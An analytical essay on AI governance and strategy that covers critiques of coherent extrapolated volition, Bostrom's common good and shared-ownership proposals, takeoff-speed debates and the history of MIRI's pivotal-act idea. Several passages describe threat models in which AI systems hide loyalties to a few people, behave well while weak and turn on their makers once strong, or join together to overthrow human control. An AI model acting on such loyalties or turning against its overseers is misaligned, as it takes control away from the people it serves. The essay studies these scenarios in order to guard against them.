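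*Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) called CEV an improvement because it replaced undefined words such as "valid" and "good". Hibbard still thought it ignored politics. Even if the Singularity Institute somehow beat Google, IBM and the Department of Defense, he expected the American government to take over its project and threaten the staff with prison if they talked. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied to patent an encryption device in 1977, only for the government to impose secrecy on it. The government later largely stopped trying to suppress cryptography research, but AI would give it a much stronger motive. If Hibbard was right, the Institute's fair intentions might not have mattered, because it would have had no political support to protect them.

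Hibbard also wanted continuing contact between an AI and humanity, rather than a final answer the AI works out beforehand. This contrast is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who meant CEV as a starting point that could rewrite or abolish itself. But contact would help people correct the AI only if they could force a change when it disagreed, and Hibbard's own plan for an AI that maximizes long-term happiness doesn't clearly allow that either.

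### Hughes and the enlightened despot

James Hughes, a sociologist who wrote about the politics of human enhancement, thought CEV belonged to a much older tradition. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) compared it to enlightened despotism, in which a monarch such as Joseph II of Austria abolishes serfdom and limits the Church's power because he believes he understands his people's needs better than they do. He also compared it to the Marxist-Leninist belief that the Party knows the workers' true interests while the workers suffer from "false consciousness".

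Hughes was writing for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and he worried about their politics more generally. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents would not affirm that multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing system. Hughes thought Yudkowsky had given up on self-government because of his work on the biases of human reasoning.

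As evidence, Hughes quoted Yudkowsky's remark that it would be silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. But Yudkowsky went on to say that a CEV would have no moral authority, that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it, and that he had to make his own decisions so that he could one day "grow up and vote". On a mailing list, Yudkowsky had also said that if the AI worked, its decisions would themselves approximate what humanity wanted. He denied that humanity's collective volition was something external that a separate AI would try to satisfy.

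These passages answer the charge that he wanted people to worship a machine, but they don't address the main comparison. People could disagree with the AI but not stop it. Immanuel Kant described Frederick the Great's rule of Prussia in much the same way, saying that people could argue as much as they liked provided they obeyed.

In a defence of CEV that Hughes quoted, Michael Anissimov argued that the comparison with human rulers fails. He argued that people evolved to be corrupted by power because their ancestors gained by rewarding allies and punishing enemies, and that an AI need not have such motives. That may well be true of a successful design, but the people who write the design have the usual human motives and would hold the power first.

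Hughes hoped instead that better communication, AI assistants and enhanced minds would help ordinary citizens understand and pursue their own interests, and so strengthen democracy. He admitted that it was hard to keep faith in liberal democracy in January 2010, after the failures of health care reform in the United States and of climate negotiations. He said he would be tempted by enlightened despotism if he believed it was the only way forward. Yudkowsky believed something close to that, so much of their dispute was about whether a safer alternative existed.

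### Bostrom's common good principle

Bostrom tried to settle some questions of legitimacy before anyone was close to winning the race to superintelligence. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, he proposed the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the good of all humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. He hoped that researchers and organizations would adopt it voluntarily at first, and that laws and treaties might later give it force.

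Companies could still make ordinary profits. Bostrom suggested that a firm might promise to share any annual profit above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars, with everyone on Earth. If it earned three trillion dollars in a year and split the extra two trillion equally among eight billion people, each would get $250.

Such a promise costs a firm little if it is made early. A firm with a one-in-a-million chance of earning three trillion dollars gives up an expected two million dollars a year. Once its chance rises to one in ten, the expected cost is 200 billion dollars a year, and its owners have a strong reason to change their minds. OpenAI made a somewhat similar promise in 2019, when it created a for-profit company, limited what investors could earn and assigned anything above the limit to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025.

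Bostrom's principle is clear about who should benefit, although "widely shared" ideals may not settle much when people disagree. It barely addresses who should have authority or how their mistakes could be corrected. Residents of Alaska receive a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund and also elect the state's government. Bostrom's windfall would give people a similar payment without giving them a vote.

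Some people have thought even the dividend matters less than it seems. A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* imagined an AI that served only an exclusive club, whose members cared enough about everyone else to spend 0.001% of the AI's resources on them. The result would be worse than a Friendly AI by a factor of 100,000. The commenter considered this difference negligible compared with the gap between a Friendly AI and an unfriendly one, presumably because even a tiny share of space's resources could support a great many good lives.

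If the only alternative is extinction, this is hard to dispute. But the club might not care about outsiders at all, or might enjoy having power over them, and a person can be rich and still have no say in how he lives. The argument would also excuse almost any seizure of power by people who claim to be preventing something worse.

### Leaving most decisions for later

By the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky preferred to avoid most of these choices. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserved CEV for people extremely confident they could align a very advanced AGI on a complicated target. Under the task-limited plan, people would make those choices later, in a stable period like the one the philosopher Toby Ord called "the long reflection" in *The Precipice* (2020).

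This plan serves fewer of its makers' values than a sovereign AI whose goals they chose, but it isn't neutral. About 60 million people die every year. If an AGI could have prevented even a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 60 million preventable deaths. The halt may still be justified to avoid extinction, but someone has to decide, and people who are dying might decide differently from those who expect to live through the delay.

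Authority is arguably a harder problem here than for CEV, because a task-directed AGI does what its operators tell it, whereas a working CEV would carry out roughly what people would want. In his 2017 account of an adequate project, Yudkowsky therefore required trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. These standards concern the understanding and motives of the people in charge. A project could meet both without the agreement of anyone outside it, and secrecy, which he also required, would keep most people from even knowing there was something to agree to. Critch's worry that such plans make other organizations hostile is partly about this lack of agreement.

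The narrower plan is easier to correct. People can rebuild destroyed chips, and a later generation can reject the opinions of an earlier one. But the operators would control every use of AGI in the meantime, and Yudkowsky didn't explain who could tell them that the stable period was over.

The Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator to deal with an emergency, usually for no more than six months. The arrangement worked for a long time, partly because others granted the dictator's power and it ended on a set date. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, after defeating everyone who could have made him step down. A project that had just disabled all its rivals would be in a similar position, and would give up its power only if it chose to.

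### Seizure of power and shared ownership

The early answers were mostly about what a winning project should aim for. They gave much less guidance on how people could authorise its decisions, or stop its leaders if those aims changed. Two works from 2025 addressed parts of this gap.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, examines how a few people might use AI to seize power. Taking over a country has required soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. AI systems might replace them. If each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing a plan, one that needs a thousand people has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret, compared with about 82% for one that needs twenty.

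Davidson and his co-authors described three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law or their institution. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those loyalties might pass from one generation of AI to the next. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI abilities for themselves, such as superhuman hacking or military planning.

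Hidden loyalties are a particular problem for CEV, because outsiders might not discover whose wishes the AI followed until it was running. Forethought's remedies include rules against AI systems helping with a coup, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful abilities so they can check one another. These measures conflict with Yudkowsky's wish to keep both the code and the main ideas secret. Each additional auditor somewhat reduces the chance of a quiet seizure of power but also makes theft somewhat more likely. A project could limit the conflict by giving auditors access only on its own premises, but it would still have to let in people it didn't choose.

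In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposed that private companies develop AGI under government regulation and let people and institutions worldwide buy shares. He compared this with a secret national project and with international bodies modelled on CERN. He argued that his model would spread the gains more widely than a national project and could rely on existing corporate law and markets, so it might be ready in time if AGI came soon.

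Shareholders would have some of what the early plans lacked, including a claim on the profits and perhaps a vote on who runs the company, but only in proportion to their money. If the company were worth ten trillion dollars, an equal share for every person on Earth would cost $1,250, which is more than someone living on three dollars a day receives in a year. Someone who invested a billion dollars would own 800,000 such shares. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but the poorest governments could afford the fewest. The country where the company is based could also override the shareholders in an emergency.

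Although wide ownership would give many more people a reason to object if a company's leaders tried to keep the benefits for themselves, it would not entitle the company to carry out a pivotal act. Shareholders can authorise a company to use its own property, but even a unanimous vote gives it no right to destroy someone else's machines.

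## How much each step depends on a local and fast takeoff

How far the leading company gets ahead of its rivals depends on takeoff. Only a company far ahead could face the choice of whether to destroy every rival's machines, which it might have the power but not the right to do. The people who worked out the six steps mostly expected takeoff to be local and fast, but some of the steps would still hold if they were wrong.

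| Step | Local and fast | Local and slow | Global and fast | Global and slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first system gets far ahead. | Holds. It finishes before rivals can respond. | Holds only while the leader keeps its gains to itself for years. | Fails. Rivals copy each advance within days. | Fails. Many suppliers stay close together. |
| Its holder, or the system itself, settles the outcome. | Likely. Nobody has time to organize against it. | Possible. Governments have years to tax, seize or attack the project. | Fails for one project, but AI systems together may escape human control. | Fails for one project, but people may gradually lose influence to AI. |
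| The danger lasts until someone ends it. | Holds, unless the winner blocks later projects. | Holds. Slower projects continue behind the leader. | Holds. Many projects become dangerous at once, with no time to learn. | Holds at first. Experience and better defences may then reduce the risk. |
| The first aligned project must end it. | Strongest. Nobody else may be able to act in time. | Weaker. Governments have time to act, with or without the leader. | Mostly fails. No project can overpower the rest, though a treaty may come too late. | Fails. Institutions and many AI systems can share the job. |
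| A limited system is enough, and safer than a sovereign. | Plausible. It meets little resistance, but its makers have had little time to test it. | Plausible. Its makers have time for tests, but rivals have time to prepare. | Doubtful. Overpowering rivals with similar AI may take a much less limited system. | Safer, but one system is not enough. Many limited systems may be. |
| Careful people should try to be first. | Strongest, if they can align the system. A few weeks may decide everything. | Fairly strong, though a state may take over the winning project. | Weak. The advantage is brief, and hurrying is dangerous. | Weakest. A lead of months matters little over decades. |

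The step of getting far ahead follows almost directly from the definition of a local takeoff. The main uncertainty in this step is whether a local takeoff can happen at all, especially a slow one.

### Whether a slow takeoff can have one winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread among many projects. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

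Kokotajlo borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. Small, technologically advanced nations had also beaten much larger empires. He concluded that a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in that era. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

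One reader doubted the German example, arguing that Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade and that the industries of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel and steel, so its tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. His examples also mostly start with great powers, which already had a large share of the world's resources. A company that starts with a hundred-thousandth of the world's income would have to increase its share far more.

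Kokotajlo also had to explain how a project could build such a lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries, but only the leader can use its own secret ones. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as AI research, because human institutions would still do much of both. During the Industrial Revolution, spies and entrepreneurs smuggled machine designs out of Britain despite its efforts to stop them, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. He expected investors to support the project in the meantime, as DeepMind's parent company had supported DeepMind through years without a profit.

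Christiano replied that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less than its competitors and can buy less computing power. Wei Dai suggested that the project could instead sell access to a system without revealing how it works. AI companies do this now, though their customers can still learn something from the answers.

Kokotajlo imagines a takeoff in which leaks shrink the leader's one-year lead to six months. He thought this would still be equivalent to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but at the speeds he had assumed, it would be equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. It would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least sixty times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

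A bigger problem emerged later. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for "decisive strategic advantage"), published by January 2021, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rival starts gaining 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months.

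The leader will also find more secrets, but it may not keep its lead. Suppose nine-tenths of its new ideas come from public research and the rest from its own work. After three years at the faster pace, it has about 63 secrets, more than twice as many as before, but is less than eight months ahead. Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the force comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the time between them shrinks.

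This also weakens the claim that a modest lead becomes enormous during takeoff. If capability doubles every two weeks, an eight-week lead amounts to a sixteenfold advantage, but only if the lead stays at eight weeks. If the doubling comes from discoveries that both projects can use, a leader that was 11% more capable stays 11% more capable, and its lead shrinks to about two days.

Kokotajlo concluded that decisive advantages become less likely the more widely takeoff spreads. He guessed that a corporation would still probably gain one if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he still doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that a company with advanced AI might take over a government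 through lobbying and activism. So a slow takeoff could have one winner, but it would probably need to be a state or control one.

### Losing control without one winner

While at FHI, Tom Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which traced how much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depends on a sudden jump in AI capability. Without one, it is much harder to argue that a single system would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It is also harder to argue that people can't solve alignment by trial and error, or that an AI would behave well while weak and turn on its makers once strong. If progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems try to turn on their makers and fail.

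Adamczewski found that Christiano and Katja Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still thought the danger came from misalignment. They argued that human values may eventually lose their influence if people use unaligned systems throughout the economy. A reader who summarized the work pointed out that a decisive advantage depends on how far the best AI is ahead of the next best, whereas people can lose influence because AIs in general are far ahead of people.

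A global takeoff could therefore be catastrophic even if no project wins. Kokotajlo came to think the most plausible disaster was something like this, with powerful AI systems in many places deciding to join together and overthrow human control. If he is right, watching for a single project pulling ahead would be a poor way to detect the danger early.

### Why the danger outlasts takeoff

The claim that the danger persists depends only on new projects continuing to appear and each still posing some risk. It doesn't require takeoff to be local or fast, though takeoff still affects how large that risk is and whether it falls.

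Suppose forty firms each build a system that carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. If they all build them within six months, none can learn much from the others, and the chance of surviving all forty is about 45%. If they build them one after another over twenty years, and each system carries a tenth less risk than the one before, the chance is about 82%. Both cases are dangerous, but ending the danger is much more urgent when takeoff is fast.

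But slow progress doesn't guarantee that people learn. In the discussion of Adamczewski's work, one participant imagined decades of increasingly serious AI accidents. After each one, some countries ban the research, while others accelerate it because they think smarter systems will help with safety. This continues until an accident causes an existential catastrophe. The participant was confident that a takeoff lasting two hundred years would be slow enough to avoid this, but was less sure about anything faster.

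The risk may persist even after someone solves alignment. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post, warns that if many people have AGIs that faithfully obey them, some will give terrible orders. Its author hopes that the first people with a superhuman AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and enforce it with as little force as possible. They would then use their AGI to work out how to build a safe sovereign. This plan is close to MIRI's sequence, but the main reason for stopping everyone else is misuse rather than misalignment.

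Christiano's gradual approach gives the best reason to think a global takeoff might end the danger by itself, as long as attacking doesn't stay much easier than defending.

### How large a lead a pivotal act needs

The first aligned project seems to need some lead over the others in order to stop them. If ten projects are level, none can disable the other nine unless several join forces, and by then they are acting more like a coalition of governments than like one project. There may also be an upper limit, because a project with an overwhelming lead could build a sovereign and would have no use for a separate act.

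The upper limit is less convincing, because a separate act is unnecessary only if a sovereign succeeds, and a large lead only provides time to attempt one. With a one-week lead, a project has almost no time to align even a limited system. With a two-year lead, it might be able to build one, but would have to use it before its rivals caught up. With a forty-year lead, it could wait decades before deciding whether to use it. But if it doesn't learn how to align a sovereign in that time, it will still have to stop its rivals eventually, or rely on governments to do it.

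Wei Dai compared the requirements of several plans in 2019, describing each as a "success story" for AI safety:

- A sovereign singleton takes over the world and acts on human values. It needs a large advantage in capability over its competitors.
- A pivotal tool carries out one decisive task for its operators and then waits for instructions. It also needs a large advantage.
- A corrigible contender follows its users' wishes and competes with other AIs for resources and influence. It needs no advantage, but it can't afford safety measures that make it much weaker than its competitors.
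- An interim quality-of-life improver is a limited AI that cures diseases, for example, while governments hold back more dangerous systems. It needs no advantage, but it depends on strong international coordination.
- A research assistant helps a project that is already slightly ahead to do better research, so that it can attempt one of the other plans later.

Sovereigns and pivotal tools therefore mainly suit local takeoffs. Contenders suit a global takeoff much better, which makes the efficiency lost to safety measures very important. If a careful AI is 30% less efficient than a reckless one, a project with a two-year lead can accept the loss, but a business in a highly competitive market may not be able to.

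### What makes a limited system attractive

Wei Dai's comparison also helps explain the preference for a limited system over a sovereign. Both need a large advantage, so the size of the lead is a poor reason to choose between them. The important difference is that a sovereign is much harder to make safe, while a pivotal tool depends much more on its operators behaving well. MIRI also based its case for a "minimal" AGI on the difficulty of alignment.

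Whether a limited system is powerful enough for a pivotal act depends partly on takeoff, although the claim that it is safer rests mainly on alignment. A system needs less power to disable data centres defended by ordinary security staff than ones defended by equally advanced AI. In a global takeoff, where defenders could have such AI, the system's makers might have to keep adding abilities until it was hardly limited.

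A slow takeoff should also give people more time to test their safety methods on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, don't think this extra testing solves the problem. The LessWrong question *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* describes the sceptics' objection that only a sudden leap would make lessons from weaker systems useless. It cites Yudkowsky's dragon story as his main answer.

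In the story, a city raises a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. The keepers can practise on the dragon while it is small, but what they learn still has to work the first time the dragon could defeat the army. That moment still comes if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons instead of one.

Yudkowsky told the story to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, who replied that the change in the dragon's strength doesn't show that the lessons will *probably* fail. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. If AIs start wanting to take over well before they can, researchers can study their attempts and test remedies. If AIs start wanting to only after they are much better than people at research, people can get their help with alignment first. The worst case is that the desire and the ability arrive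 close together, and fast progress makes that more likely.

Yudkowsky is right that even a slow takeoff includes at least one test where failure would be final, but Shlegeris is right that people might be much better prepared for it. The value of that preparation depends on how much a dangerous system differs from the ones they practised on, and the analogies to dragons and to machines shipped to Australia don't show how large that difference will be.

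### How quickly the case for being first weakens

Trying to be first makes sense only if a lead lets the winner improve the outcome by more than the race worsens it. As leads shrink, the winner can improve the outcome less, but hurrying may do just as much harm.

Suppose a careful project's victory lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points if the winner can settle the outcome, and otherwise doesn't change it. Trying to win also makes the project's rivals hurry, which raises the risk by three points.

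| Chance that the winner can settle the outcome | Effect of trying to be first and succeeding |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | Risk falls by 7 points |
| 50% | Risk falls by 2 points |
| 30% | No change |
| 10% | Risk rises by 2 points |

A smaller lead makes a pivotal act harder to carry out, but it can make racing harmful, which is a good reason to think that the advice to be first weakens fastest as the lead shrinks. The example leaves out some smaller benefits of being ahead, such as setting an example or influencing regulation. It also assumes that the careful project wins, and racing looks worse if winning is uncertain.

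The advice can hold even if a local takeoff is unlikely. One reader of Adamczewski's work thought that many people motivated by the possibility of a sudden jump considered it less than 50% likely, but likely enough to prepare for. In the example, someone who puts the chance of a decisive lead at 40% would still slightly favour racing. But preparing for an unlikely takeoff by studying alignment is much safer than preparing by racing, because studying alignment doesn't usually make rivals hurry.

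Shlegeris argued in 2022, in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, that a slow takeoff also changes who works on safety. If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was before takeoff, so people already worried about extinction will do most of the alignment research. If it is slow, companies will run into many of the same problems in weaker systems and work on them for commercial reasons. People worried about extinction should then look for the problems those companies are likely to neglect.

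Shlegeris had come to think that companies would try simple versions of several alignment proposals without any prompting. For instance, if they use AI systems to answer questions, they will naturally also use them to help check new systems' answers. A careful group then gains less by building the first AGI itself, because its rivals will be less careless than it feared. It might do more good by finding a flaw that its rivals have all missed.

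*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* draws a similar lesson for politics. In a very fast takeoff, the first team might control the whole process and do everything right without lobbying anyone. The slower the takeoff, the more people should work on influencing governments and companies, and the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance.

Even a local and fast takeoff supports racing only if the winner can align its system. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that nobody is close to being able to do this. If a superintelligence won't do what its makers want, their good intentions make no difference. In the example, a careful victory would then not lower the risk, but hurrying would still add three points to it.

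*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, questions the political reason for racing. If AI transforms the world and stays aligned, Alexander finds it hard to worry about which country's leader was ahead. He argues that Xi Jinping imprisoned Uighurs because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled such a technology. This seems too optimistic, since rulers also persecute people out of contempt or ideology, and the same technology would let them do it without fear of losing power. Alexander still thinks that if nothing better is possible, the second-best outcome is for the good guys to win.

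### Where MIRI's 2017 list depends on takeoff

MIRI never mentioned takeoff speed in its 2017 list, but several of the steps assume something about takeoff:

- The winning project needs a lead large enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. This rules out a global takeoff in which everyone stays level.
- A "reasonably small set" of science and engineering tasks is enough to end the danger. That is plausible if the project's rivals can't resist, but much less plausible if they have similar systems.
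- AGI arrives before any other technology that could end the danger. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI might first speed up work on human intelligence enhancement or on ways of verifying a treaty.
- Fixing an unsuitable design would take years. That delay is dangerous only if a rival might finish in the meantime.

Most of these assumptions concern the project's lead rather than the speed of takeoff. A coalition with a ten-year lead could follow the whole list even if takeoff lasted five years. The assumption about other technologies comes closest to requiring a fast takeoff, because a fast takeoff leaves little time between advanced AI and AGI.

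The list also assumes that the project can refrain from using all its power. A local takeoff in the 2008 sense ends with a superintelligence that no later project can catch. A project with a minimal AGI would stop well short of that, so its rivals could catch up unless it acted against them. The pivotal act is therefore needed partly because the project holds the takeoff back.

### What led to the pivotal act

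People at MIRI had at least three beliefs that could have led them to the idea of a pivotal act. They thought one project might become strong enough to stop all the others, that aligning a sovereign was extremely hard, and that governments probably wouldn't agree to stop in time. Since they often held all three, the best evidence of how much each belief mattered comes from cases where one changed or someone rejected it.

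| Who and when | Takeoff | Alignment | Coordination | Preferred way to end the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2004–2006 | Probably local and fast | Very hard, but a small project might align a sovereign | Worldwide agreement unworkable | A sovereign Friendly AI |
| Dewey, 2015 | Fast | Harder than building AI alone | Possible | Any of four strategies |
| MIRI, 2017 | Speed not mentioned, but one project has a lead | Highly difficult, and harder with each added capability | Not discussed directly | A limited AGI |
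| Kokotajlo, 2019 | Perhaps slow and widespread | Success uncertain | A ban might need an AI project's help | Perhaps a project that helps the United Nations enforce a ban |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Several projects may have AGI within months or a few years | Even a limited AGI probably too hard | Very unlikely to work | A pivotal act |
| MIRI, since 2023 | Dangerous whether fast or slow | Nobody is likely to manage it in time | Difficult, but the best hope | An international halt |

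Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff and doubted there would be worldwide agreement for more than a decade before he adopted the limited system. Those beliefs can explain why he wanted one project to protect everyone, but not why he changed his mind about what kind of AI it should build. The reason he gave was the difficulty of alignment.

Dewey's paper assumed a fast takeoff, but he considered international coordination a serious option, so he didn't conclude that one project had to act. Kokotajlo imagined a single project policing AGI development even in a slow takeoff, though by helping the United Nations. Expecting a fast takeoff therefore seems neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for this kind of reasoning.

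By 2021, Yudkowsky also assumed a less local takeoff than the one he had defended against Hanson, because he expected several projects to reach AGI within a fairly short time. This made a pivotal act more necessary, because a single unbeatable winner would have had no rivals to stop. He still expected that one advanced system could overpower the world, which made the act possible and each unaligned rival dangerous.

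The job was left to AI developers because of pessimism about coordination, which was common well beyond MIRI. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* discusses Scott Alexander's list of objections. Two of them were that campaigners would mostly slow American companies and the most careful ones, so that foreign or reckless projects got there first, and that the coordination needed to prevent this would be too hard. Neither objection depends on a takeoff lasting days, since both would apply to a race lasting twenty years.

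MIRI's change of strategy in 2023 is probably the best test of whether expecting a local takeoff was enough to support the pivotal act. Its leaders became more pessimistic about aligning an AGI in time and somewhat more hopeful about the public and governments, and they stopped looking to an aligned project to end the danger. Nothing in their stated reasons suggests that they had come to expect a slow or global takeoff. If expecting a local takeoff had been enough, they should have kept recommending the pivotal act.

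These cases involve a small number of people who influenced one another, and their published reasons may differ from their actual ones. MIRI said in 2017 that it had not yet written up much of its strategic thinking in any detail. Still, the documents support the conclusion that these people could imagine a decisive project because they expected that one system could overpower the world, thought it necessary because they were pessimistic about coordination, and reduced its task from running the future to carrying out one act because they were pessimistic about alignment.

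Kokotajlo has since put more weight on governments too. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he co-wrote, recommends that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that neither feels it has to race and both can delay superintelligence.
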